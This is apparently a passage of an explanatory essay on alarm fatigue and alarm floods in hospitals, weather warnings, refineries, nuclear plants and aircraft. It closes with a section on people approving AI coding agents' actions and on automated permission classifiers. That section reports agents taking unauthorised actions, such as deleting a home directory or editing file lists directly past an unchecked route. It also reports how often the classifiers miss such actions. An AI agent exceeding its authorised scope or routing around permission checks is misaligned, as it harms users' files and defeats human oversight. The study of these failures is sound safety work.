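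Designers therefore can't assume that one kind of error always does more harm to people's performance. Wickens and Colcombe went from 10 misses and 10 false alarms to 4 misses and 16 false alarms, a much smaller change than giving someone 32 false alarms in 40 safe trials.

### When an aid is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people tend to do worse with an aid than without it when the aid is less than about 70% accurate. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) estimated this threshold more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies. Their estimate was 65%, but the results varied so much that the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

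This threshold is easy to misuse because "accuracy" here means the share of all cases the aid gets right, including those where it correctly stays silent. By this measure, the detector at the start of this section is 99% accurate even though 99% of its alarms are false, and a broken detector that never sounded would be more accurate still, at 99.99%.

Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their threshold to software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The software passed easily if they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly not flagged, and failed if they counted none. They would have preferred to use the share of alarms that were true, but the studies showed no reliable link between that share and whether an aid helped. The experiments therefore support a rough rule for aids used where danger is common, but nobody has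 established a minimum for detectors of rare events.

### Alarms in intensive care

Hospital monitors produce many alarms. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. They counted 2,558,760, most of them silent messages on a screen. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

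Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms against the recorded heart traces, blood pressure and medical records, and found that 88.8% were false. The rate varied with the type of alarm, from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat. One patient with weak electrical signals produced 45% of these alarms, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the rate for a typical patient.

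Many false alarms had simple causes. A patient brushing their teeth can shake the electrodes and produce a trace that looks like a deadly rhythm, even while another electrode pair shows a normal heartbeat. Monitors also have a setting for patients with pacemakers, but staff had turned it on for only a third of those patients. One patient with a long-standing irregular heartbeat set off 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody had adjusted the alarm limits.

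A true alarm could also be useless. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers of the heart, only 12 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. These counts exclude one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Hospital researchers therefore often count *non-actionable* alarms, which include true alarms that require no response. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* cites estimates from earlier studies that 72% to 99% of alarms are non-actionable.

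Drew and colleagues recorded alarms but not how nurses responded to them. In 2015, Bonafide and colleagues measured responses by filming care in a children's hospital. In 210 hours of video with 36 nurses, 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward were non-actionable. Nurses responded more slowly when a patient had had more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. This is consistent with the cry-wolf effect, but nurses may also have been slower because they were busy.

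A larger study by the same group in 2017 accounted for more of these other influences and found no link between response time and the number of non-actionable alarms a nurse had recently heard. Nurses typically took 10.4 minutes to respond, but only 1.2 minutes for alarms signalling a lethal rhythm. They were slower when a relative was at the bedside, perhaps because they expected the relative to call for help, and took more than twice as long in the eighth hour of a shift as in the second. Apparently, they were using what they knew about each patient to decide which alarms could wait, and were also getting tired.

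The number of alarms may have only a small effect on how quickly staff respond to urgent ones. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm in 11 seconds and a low-severity one in 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour delayed confirmation of a high-severity alarm by one second, while about five extra alarms an hour delayed confirmation of a low-severity one by the same amount. Staff can confirm an alarm just by pressing a button, so these times do not show how quickly anyone reached the patient.

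*Alarm fatigue* usually means that staff become less responsive after too many alarms. The danger has been recognised since at least 2010, when a patient died at an American hospital after several low-heart-rate alarms that none of the staff remembered hearing. But Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, note that researchers still have no agreed definition of it and have not studied it enough. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* adds that researchers have no agreed way to measure it and no good evidence of how much it grows as alarms become more frequent. The evidence that hospital monitors produce too many useless alarms is therefore much stronger than the evidence of how much those alarms slow nurses down.

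### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false, and studies disagree about whether this makes people less likely to take shelter.

Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed people who had been under a tornado warning and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves.

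Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found that neither a county's false-alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they would take protective action. People who believed that more of the warnings were false were more likely to say they would.

The studies measured different outcomes. Deaths matter more than survey answers, but they also depend on housing, the time of day and the tornado's strength, which a statistical comparison can adjust for only imperfectly. Survey respondents may overstate how careful they are. Both surveys found that residents had little idea of their county's actual false-alarm rate, so if false warnings do reduce sheltering, people are probably not calculating the odds. They may remember a few wasted trips to the basement, or copy neighbours who no longer go.

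Taking shelter would usually be worthwhile even if few warnings proved true, because it takes a few minutes and may save a life. Ignoring a warning is easier to justify for someone who would have to leave a mobile home and drive to a shelter, especially at night.

### Different reasons for ignoring alarms

People can stop responding to an alarm because they have decided it is not worth answering, no longer notice it, or are worn out. These causes look the same in a record of unanswered alarms, but they need different remedies.

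*Rational discounting* is a reasonable judgement that an alarm is too often false, or the danger too minor, to justify responding. Telling people to be more vigilant is unlikely to change this, since their judgement may be correct. A better remedy is to make more of the alarms true or make them easier to check. Drew and colleagues recorded 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart trace that can indicate poor blood supply. The change must last at least a minute to count as such a sign, but 91% of the alarms ended sooner. Having the monitor wait a minute before sounding would remove nearly all of these useless alarms but delay the rest by a minute.

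When people discount an alarm too heavily, managers can explain what is at stake and show them how often the alarm is right. Designers have also tried alarms that distinguish a probable danger from a possible one, but Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a middle level to their aircraft alert.

*Habituation* is the automatic weakening of a reaction to something repeated, as when a person who lives by a railway stops noticing the trains. It does not depend on how accurate people think an alarm is, so it can affect someone who firmly believes that every alarm matters. It can also affect people who approve an AI agent's actions, if they see the same prompt many times a day. The remedy is to use the signal less often and to reserve a separate sound for the most serious dangers.

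*Fatigue* in the ordinary sense is tiredness from responding to alarms. True alarms cause it as well as false ones, so greater accuracy helps only if it reduces the total number. More staff, shorter shifts and fewer patients per nurse would also help. The slower responses late in a shift at the children's hospital fit fatigue better than discounting, because the alarms were presumably no less accurate in the eighth hour than in the second.

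Boston Medical Center addressed all three problems at once on a cardiac unit. Staff found that many alarms were low-level heart-rate warnings, which stopped by themselves and seldom led nurses to act. The hospital widened some alarm limits, silenced many minor warnings, and raised the remaining heart-rate alarms to the highest level so that they sounded until a nurse came. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967. The hospital reported no harm from missed events during the trial, and emergency calls for patients in cardiac or respiratory arrest fell by half.

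The fall in alarms is too large to be chance, but the fall in emergency calls is much weaker evidence, because such calls are rare on a single unit and there was no comparison unit. A short trial could also easily miss a rare danger that the old settings would have caught. Hospitals that make similar changes could introduce them on different wards at different times, and compare both how often the monitors sound and how quickly nurses reach patients who need help.

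## Alarm floods and misread indications

In an *alarm flood*, alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. Even a true alarm can be useless if it arrives with hundreds of others. More accurate detectors do not prevent this, because every reading that triggered an alarm may really be outside its limits.

### How one fault sets off hundreds of alarms

Suppose a pump in a chemical plant stops. The flow downstream drops below its limit and sets off an alarm. The tank that feeds the pump starts to overfill, the vessel that the pump supplies starts to empty, and a furnace with too little liquid flowing through it overheats. Many readings have two limits, such as "high" and "very high", so each can set off two alarms. If automatic trips then shut down the furnace, every machine that stops adds another alarm, and the units that depend on the furnace begin to drift out of range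 too. A reading that hovers around its limit may set off the same alarm every few seconds.

Control-room screens usually list alarms in order of arrival, which may not be the order of cause and effect. Suppose a pump is failing because a bearing is overheating. The bearing warms by 1 degree a minute and its alarm is set 10 degrees above normal, so it sounds after ten minutes. Meanwhile, the weakened pump lets the level in a small vessel fall by 5 percentage points a minute. The low-level alarm is set 10 points below normal, so it sounds after two minutes, and the operator learns of the symptom eight minutes before the cause.

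Sometimes the cause of an alarm flood has no alarm of its own. Foord's *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction* reprints an account of a fictional accident that the researchers Bransby and Jenkins based on real events. A scaffolder slips and shuts off the air supply to a valve, which closes and trips a reactor. More than 30 alarms a minute follow for 20 minutes, and the operator silences them without looking at the list. When he later pages through it, he overlooks the alarm for a high tank level, halfway down the fifth of eight pages.

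Plants have so many alarms partly because alarms became easy to add. According to IChemE's training material, until the 1970s each one took up space on a panel, so engineers had to justify it. In a modern control system, they can add one with a click of a mouse.

### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in eleven minutes

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Staff shut down most of the site but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. It exploded about five hours later.

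HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* traces the explosion to a valve that was shut when the control system indicated it was open. The valve was on the outlet of the debutaniser, a column that separates light gases from petrol. Liquid kept flowing in until the column was full, then escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, which burns off waste gas. The liquid filled the drum meant to catch it and ran on into a pipe built only for gas. The pipe broke at a corroded bend and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which ignited 110 metres away. Marsh (2020), in *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*, reports that 26 people were injured and none killed, since few people were on site on a Sunday.

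In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds on average. If an operator needed 30 seconds to read, understand and deal with each alarm, the two could have handled about 43. The alarms' priority levels did little to help them choose which 43, because engineers had given high priority to 87% of the control system's 2,040 alarms.

The operators could have found the blockage by comparing the flow of liquid into the debutaniser with the flow out. But their screens gave no overview of the process, and Marsh recommends that overview displays include this comparison. They could also have shut down the cracker without knowing what was wrong with it. HSE lists the attempt to keep it running among the failures, along with the excessive number of alarms.

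Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion. Years earlier, the refinery had replaced the drum's automatic pump-out system, which sent liquid quickly to storage tanks, with one that recycled it slowly. The change saved hydrocarbons but left less time to respond when the drum began to fill.

### Three Mile Island: a lamp and a water level

At about 4:00 am on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. As designed, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor shut down within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and let coolant escape for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

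The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed.

The operators then misjudged how much water was in the reactor. The plant had no direct measure of this, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank with steam at the top. Normally, a high level in the pressuriser means that the reactor is full. But the stuck valve was at the top of the pressuriser. As steam escaped through it, the pressure fell until water in the reactor began to boil. The steam bubbles pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water.

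Emergency pumps had started automatically two minutes into the accident, adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had learned in training never to let the system fill completely, because pressure would then be hard to control. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The commission concluded that the pumps would have prevented damage to the core, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left them running. Later inspections found that about half the core had melted.

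More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell far behind and at one point jammed. One operator, Craig Faust, later told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

The flood made it harder to correct the mistake, but it probably did less harm than the misleading level reading. The operators cut the emergency flow because they thought they understood the situation, and they explained away evidence against their view. The pipe beyond the relief valve reached 285°F, and an emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But a small leak had kept that pipe at nearly 200°F for some time before the accident, so a high reading was no longer much of a warning, as with a detector that often gives false alarms. The shift supervisor attributed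 the extra heat to the valve's brief opening.

A clearer display could have corrected both misreadings. The President's Commission noted that instruments showed the coolant's pressure and temperature, but none showed directly that the combination meant the water was turning to steam. The NRC later required reactors to have instruments showing the relief valve's actual position and how close the coolant was to boiling.

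The misreading was also foreseeable. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps as the pressuriser level rose. The reactor was at only 9% power and suffered no serious harm. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues in writing that operators needed clear instructions for this situation, but none reached them before the accident.

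### One horn for two dangers

On 14 August 2005, a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios took off from Larnaca with its cabin-pressure control set to manual. Engineers had left it that way after a test, and the pilots missed this in their checks. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-300 Helios Airways Flight 52, HCY522*, a horn sounded as the aircraft climbed through about 12,000 feet, because the cabin air had become as thin as it is at 10,000 feet. The pilots briefly pulled back the throttles and then continued to climb, when they should have put on oxygen masks and descended.

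The same horn sounds on the ground if an aircraft is not correctly set up for take-off, and the captain radioed the airline that he had this take-off warning. Boeing had assumed that pilots would not confuse the two warnings, since one applies only on the ground and the other only in the air. But pilots hear the take-off warning fairly often, sometimes because they are testing it, and most never hear the cabin warning during a flight. Under stress, people tend to respond to an alarm according to its most familiar meaning.

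A caution light then hid a second clue. It came on if either the electronics lacked cooling or the passengers' oxygen masks dropped, and the thin air caused both at about the same time. The pilots left the light on for 53 seconds, so it could not come on again for the second event. The captain was asking about the cooling equipment when radio contact ended. Both pilots lost consciousness, and the aircraft flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people on board.

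Investigators later found ten earlier reports of pilots mistaking the 737's pressure warning for the take-off warning. The American regulator, the FAA, already required crews to put on oxygen masks as soon as the pressure warning sounded, but this did not help pilots who did not recognise the warning. After the crash, the FAA ordered clearer instructions in 2006. Crews went on misreading the horn, so in 2008 it required a briefing about the horn before the first flight of each day. In 2011 and 2013 it ordered separate warning lights for the two conditions, so that pilots short of oxygen did not have to remember what the horn meant.

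### A warning that stopped as the danger grew

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, causing the autopilot to disconnect. One of the co-pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft *stalled*, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down.

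A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. It then stopped, even though the stall had worsened. The system treated angle measurements as invalid when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, and it gave no warning without a valid angle, so a pilot who responded wrongly to the stall could silence the alarm. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but the aviation magazine Flying reports that investigators found it could bring the measurements back into the valid range and restart the warning.

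This probably added to the pilots' confusion, but it cannot explain why they failed to respond to the first 54 seconds of warning. The Flight Safety Foundation writes that they either thought the stall warnings were false or took the aircraft's shaking as a sign that it was flying too fast. They also had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The investigators recommended reviewing how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds. One option is to keep the warning on after the measurements become invalid, until other evidence shows that the aircraft has recovered. This would prolong a false warning if the sensors had failed in normal flight.

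### A silent tank

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. About three hours before the explosion, the tank's level gauge had stuck while the tank was still filling. The high-level alarm used the same gauge, so it did not sound.

A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the tank was full. Foord explains that the switch was a new type, and nobody on site realised that it would move to its test position unless someone locked it correctly. It was in that position on the night of the overflow. The depot had a gauge, an alarm and an automatic trip, but none could respond to the rising petrol.

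Staff knew that some of this equipment was unreliable. *Buncefield* (Macleod, 2025) reports that they had called for repairs to one sticking gauge 14 times in three months. They set an alarm clock to ring when a tank ought to be nearly full, based on the space left in it and the filling rate. But they could do this only for the one pipeline whose flow they had some control over, and the petrol that overflowed came through another.

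A silent alarm indicates that a tank is safe only if the alarm still works, so the control system needs a way to distinguish a steady level from a failed gauge. At Buncefield, the gauge showed a constant level while a pipeline was delivering petrol to the tank. An alarm that sounds when the level does not rise during filling would have detected this without a new sensor in the tank, but it would need flow data from the pipeline and would give a false alarm if those data were wrong.

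### What the alarm standards ask for

EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, after Milford Haven. HSE has endorsed the guide's third edition as balanced advice, according to EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods*. An American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009, and the international standard IEC 62682 built on it in 2014.

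EEMUA 191 defines an alarm by how it appears to an operator, typically as a sound, a flashing light and a message. Two other definitions count a signal as an alarm only if it calls for a timely response, so they exclude a message that a pump has started normally, even if it flashes and beeps.

Foord reports that EEMUA 191 lists a long-term average of less than one alarm every five minutes as manageable for one operator, along with fewer than ten in the ten minutes after a major upset. ISA-18.2 similarly defines a flood as starting when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when it falls below five in ten minutes. The rate at Milford Haven was about 26 times the starting threshold.

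A plant needs to meet both the average and the peak target, because a low average can hide a flood. Suppose an operator receives two alarms an hour for a 30-day month, plus one flood of 275 in eleven minutes. The average is 2.4 an hour, well within the limit of 12. The targets also don't reflect how hard each alarm is to deal with. Nine alarms in ten minutes could overwhelm an operator if each needed a telephone call and a decision.

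### How plants compare

About 20 years after Milford Haven, Foord found that many process plants, offshore platforms and onshore terminals still missed the targets. Organisations almost always said yes when asked whether they had high alarm rates. One gas platform in the Mediterranean had 6,000 alarms, half of them top priority.

Foord's figures for a North Sea oil platform, which exclude 1,941 fire and gas alarms, can be compared with the EEMUA targets:

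| Priority | EEMUA target share | EEMUA target rate for one operator | Share on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical or emergency | About 20 alarms in all | Very rare | 7% (189 alarms) |
| High | 5% | Fewer than 5 a shift | 35% |
| Medium | 15% | Fewer than 2 an hour | None |
| Low | 80% | Fewer than 10 an hour | 59% |

Two operators shared the platform's 189 emergency alarms, so each had almost five times the recommended number. They found the system a distraction rather than a help.

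A comparison from the 2000s, which alarm-management textbooks often reproduce, gives averages of about 1,200 alarms a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. The limit of one alarm every five minutes would allow 288 a day. Peaks ranged from 180 to 350 alarms in ten minutes. These figures may not describe today's plants. Companies seldom publish their alarm counts, and those that have recently improved their systems have more reason to do so than others.

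Plants also have a financial reason to improve. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note on human factors, quotes a trade magazine's estimate that a typical plant could save about $3.5 million a year through good control during upsets. The estimate covers the benefits of better control in general and doesn't isolate the savings from fewer alarms.

### Deciding which alarms to keep

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) describes alarm management as a cycle. A company first writes down its general rules, then identifies possible alarms, reviews them, and monitors how the system performs. The review is called *rationalisation*. Operators and engineers go through the alarms one at a time and ask:

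1. What has gone wrong when this alarm sounds?
2. What will happen if nobody responds, and how soon?
3. What should the operator do?
4. Does another alarm already prompt the same action?
5. At what reading should it sound?

If the operator can do nothing, the team removes the alarm or changes it to a log entry. If two alarms call for the same action, the team may keep only one. The team records each decision and the reason, so nobody later restores a useless alarm or removes a necessary one without knowing why it is there.

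The team chooses the alarm reading by working backwards from the harm. Suppose a tank fills by 1 percentage point a minute and overflows at 100%. If an operator needs 20 minutes to phone another terminal and have it stop the flow, the alarm must sound at 80% or lower. Foord notes that the nuclear industry allows operators at least 30 minutes, which here would mean an alarm at 70% or lower. But if the tank often holds 75% in normal use, an alarm at 70% would often sound needlessly. The plant might then do better to keep less in the tank, shorten the response or install an automatic shut-off.

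An alarm set at the wrong level can be useless. At a refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005, the high-level alarm in one column was set below the normal liquid level for starting up, so it would sound during ordinary start-ups as well as dangerous ones.

Removing an alarm can also be dangerous. A team may judge an alarm redundant because another sensor covers the same fault, without noticing that both sensors share a power supply or that the other one often sticks. Before removing the alarm, the team can check old records for times when only that alarm gave warning. Rare faults may not appear in those records, so the team also has to think through how each remaining sensor could fail.

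*Prioritisation* ranks alarms highest when a late response would do the most harm and the operator has the least time to act. Foord's model is the nuclear submarine, which has only about 30 alarms, for conditions that could kill someone or sink the vessel, and treats thousands of other deviations as warnings. However, operators may neglect a low-priority alarm that is the first sign of something serious. A team can reduce this risk by having the system raise an alarm's priority automatically if the reading gets worse or nobody responds in time.

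### Hiding alarms without losing the one that matters

Some alarms are useful only under certain conditions. A low-flow alarm matters while a pump is running but not when staff have turned it off. *Suppression* automatically hides alarms under conditions engineers chose in advance. After a compressor trips, for example, the system might show the trip and hide the 40 other alarms that normally follow.

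The rule can fail if the system's record of the plant's condition is wrong. If the rule hides a flow alarm whenever the system has commanded a valve to close, the alarm will stay hidden when the valve sticks open, as one did at Three Mile Island. A safer rule uses the valve's measured position, preferably confirmed by a flow measurement. Showing only the first alarm in a group has a similar weakness, because the first alarm may indicate a symptom rather than the cause, as with the overheating bearing.

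Suppression can also hide a second fault that occurs during the first. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how often this happens and how much an operator would notice in the unfiltered flood. Suppose operators spot the main problem in 50% of compressor trips when all the alarms appear, and in 90% when the system hides the 40 expected ones. Suppose also that in 1 trip in 500, one of the hidden alarms is for a separate fault, which an operator would have spotted 20% of the time without suppression. Suppression then helps operators catch the main problem in 40 more trips out of 100, but makes them miss the separate fault in 1 more trip out of 2,500. It is worthwhile unless missing the separate fault does more than 1,000 times as much harm as missing the main problem. A few faults may be that harmful, such as a poisonous gas leak in an occupied building, and engineers should leave the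 alarms for those out of the suppression rule.

Repeated alarms are simpler to remedy. A single alarm that repeats every 15 seconds adds 240 alarms an hour, 20 times EEMUA's limit for all the alarms an operator receives. Engineers can reduce the repeats by setting a gap between the level at which the alarm sounds and the level at which it clears. A tank alarm might sound at 80% and clear only when the level falls below 77%, so small ripples around 80% would not set it off again. A short delay before the alarm sounds, as with hospital monitors, also helps, but it is a poor choice for a danger that develops within seconds, such as very cold liquid reaching a steel pipe and possibly cracking it.

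*Shelving* lets an operator hide a troublesome alarm for a limited time, for instance while a technician repairs its sensor. The system records who hid the alarm and why, keeps it on a visible list, and restores it automatically when the time runs out. The main danger is that the next shift may not know the alarm is hidden. A plant can require operators to review the list at each handover, prohibit shelving the most important alarms, and have someone monitor the hazard another way in the meantime, such as by reading a tank gauge every half hour.

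Without an official way to shelve alarms, operators may find their own. At one liquefied natural gas plant, an alarm would not sound again until somebody reset it by hand. Foord reports that operators deliberately left annoying alarms unreset, and anyone could also forget to reset an important one. This made the control room as quiet as proper shelving would, but it was more dangerous because it hid alarms with no time limit or formal approval.

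Even a well-managed system can produce an alarm flood, and staff need to know how to respond. Foord found that organisations with too many alarms almost never covered this in training. Managers could agree with operators beforehand to shut the unit down or stop its feed if a flood lasts more than a few minutes and nobody can explain it. Some shutdowns would prove unnecessary, and shutting down has its own hazards, so engineers would have to work out a safe sequence for each unit. Operators could then practise it on a simulator with the alarms sounding.

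## People approving the actions of AI agents

An approval prompt is an alarm that stops the job until somebody answers it. Unlike a smoke detector, which sounds when it senses smoke, the prompt usually appears because of the type of action the agent is about to take, whether or not anything is wrong. Anthropic says that its programming agent, Claude Code, requests approval in manual mode before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. Programmers need these actions all day and most are harmless, so most of the prompts are false alarms.

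### What the prompt shows

A shell command is a line of text that tells a computer to do something, such as run a program or delete a folder. The approval prompt shows the person this line, but its effect can depend on files the person has not seen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code is in the file setup.py. Punctuation can also change what a command does. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because an unquoted tilde is shorthand for that directory.

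Filters that check the text of a command have the same weakness. A filter that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, will not stop a line of Python that deletes the same file.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158, the agent had done confirmed harm, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 reports. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision (some reports involved both). These counts do not measure how often approval fails, because people rarely file a report when they read a prompt and refuse a dangerous command.

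### How people answer

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company sees this as a sign of *approval fatigue*, in which people who have approved many actions stop reading them closely. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

Neither figure proves that people are careless. If only 1 command in 100 deserved refusal, a perfectly careful person would approve 99%. People may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. Better evidence comes from how often users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have used the bypass mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands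 run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any code written in a language such as Python, which in practice can run almost any command.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). About a third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their care in such surveys. One interviewee complained that having to click "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using a fast tool.

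But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. Like the nurses who responded to lethal-rhythm alarms sooner than to other alarms, they seem to use what they know to decide which requests deserve attention, but this works only if they can recognize the dangerous ones.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command among routine ones. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier it offers as a replacement for manual approval.

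The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how far their decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and the tester, the testers would have stopped only six that the classifier allowed. The share blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%, but someone would have been interrupted for every command.

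Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts might have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue during the session cannot explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start. Many may have already had a habit of approving prompts, or not have understood the commands.

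Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, and had nothing to lose if a command did damage. People might be more careful when protecting their own work, but less careful when they don't know they are being evaluated.

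The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A program that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so 89% is impressive only if the classifier also allows ordinary work. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier with a list of dangerous actions.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier, an AI grader found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each, so this evidence is weaker than the experiment's. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

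### What the replacement classifier misses

Anthropic made the classifier the default for its individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the classifier checks. It does not check when the agent reads files. It also does not check edits to files inside the project, because programmers can usually review and reverse them. Most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or the results of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

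The check has two stages. A quick filter, set to err towards blocking, stops 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower stage then reconsiders whatever the filter stopped, which cuts false blocks to 0.4% but raises misses from 6.6% to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate after both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

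*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifier on harder cases. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or old branches of code. The requests are often vague, and the items the agent may change sit next to similar ones it must leave alone.

The agent attempted 142 unauthorised actions, and 115 (81%) went through. Of those 115, 51 were file edits that the classifier never checked. In the file-deletion tasks, for example, the agent often could not find the expected command, so it edited the list of stored files directly. Among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

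In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test that November with newer software. They also tested two other programming agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, each with its own automatic checker. The three checkers missed between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions, and none blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

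Much of the difference from Anthropic's results comes from what each test counts as dangerous. In AmPermBench, a user might ask for the deletion of old files from certain projects without saying whose files. The answer key allows only the user's own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the November test, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating which files, jobs or services the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

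| Checker | Out-of-scope actions missed, original request | Missed with limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Blocked with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, as they do when a detector gets better information rather than a different threshold. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, they attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the added sentences came from the answer key, and real users might leave something out.

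Missing rules only partly explain the checkers' failures. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised. The company's examples of actions to block include deleting branches of code after a vague request to "clean up old branches". By that standard, the classifier should have blocked many of the actions it allowed.

When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's checks on a stronger model, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but false blocks rose from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 authorised actions. The stronger model refused to answer any of the second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict.

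AmPermBench had no human reviewers, so it cannot show whether people would have done better. The person who made the request has the advantage of knowing whose files they meant, but they can use that knowledge only if the approval prompt shows who owns the files.

### How much to send to a reviewer

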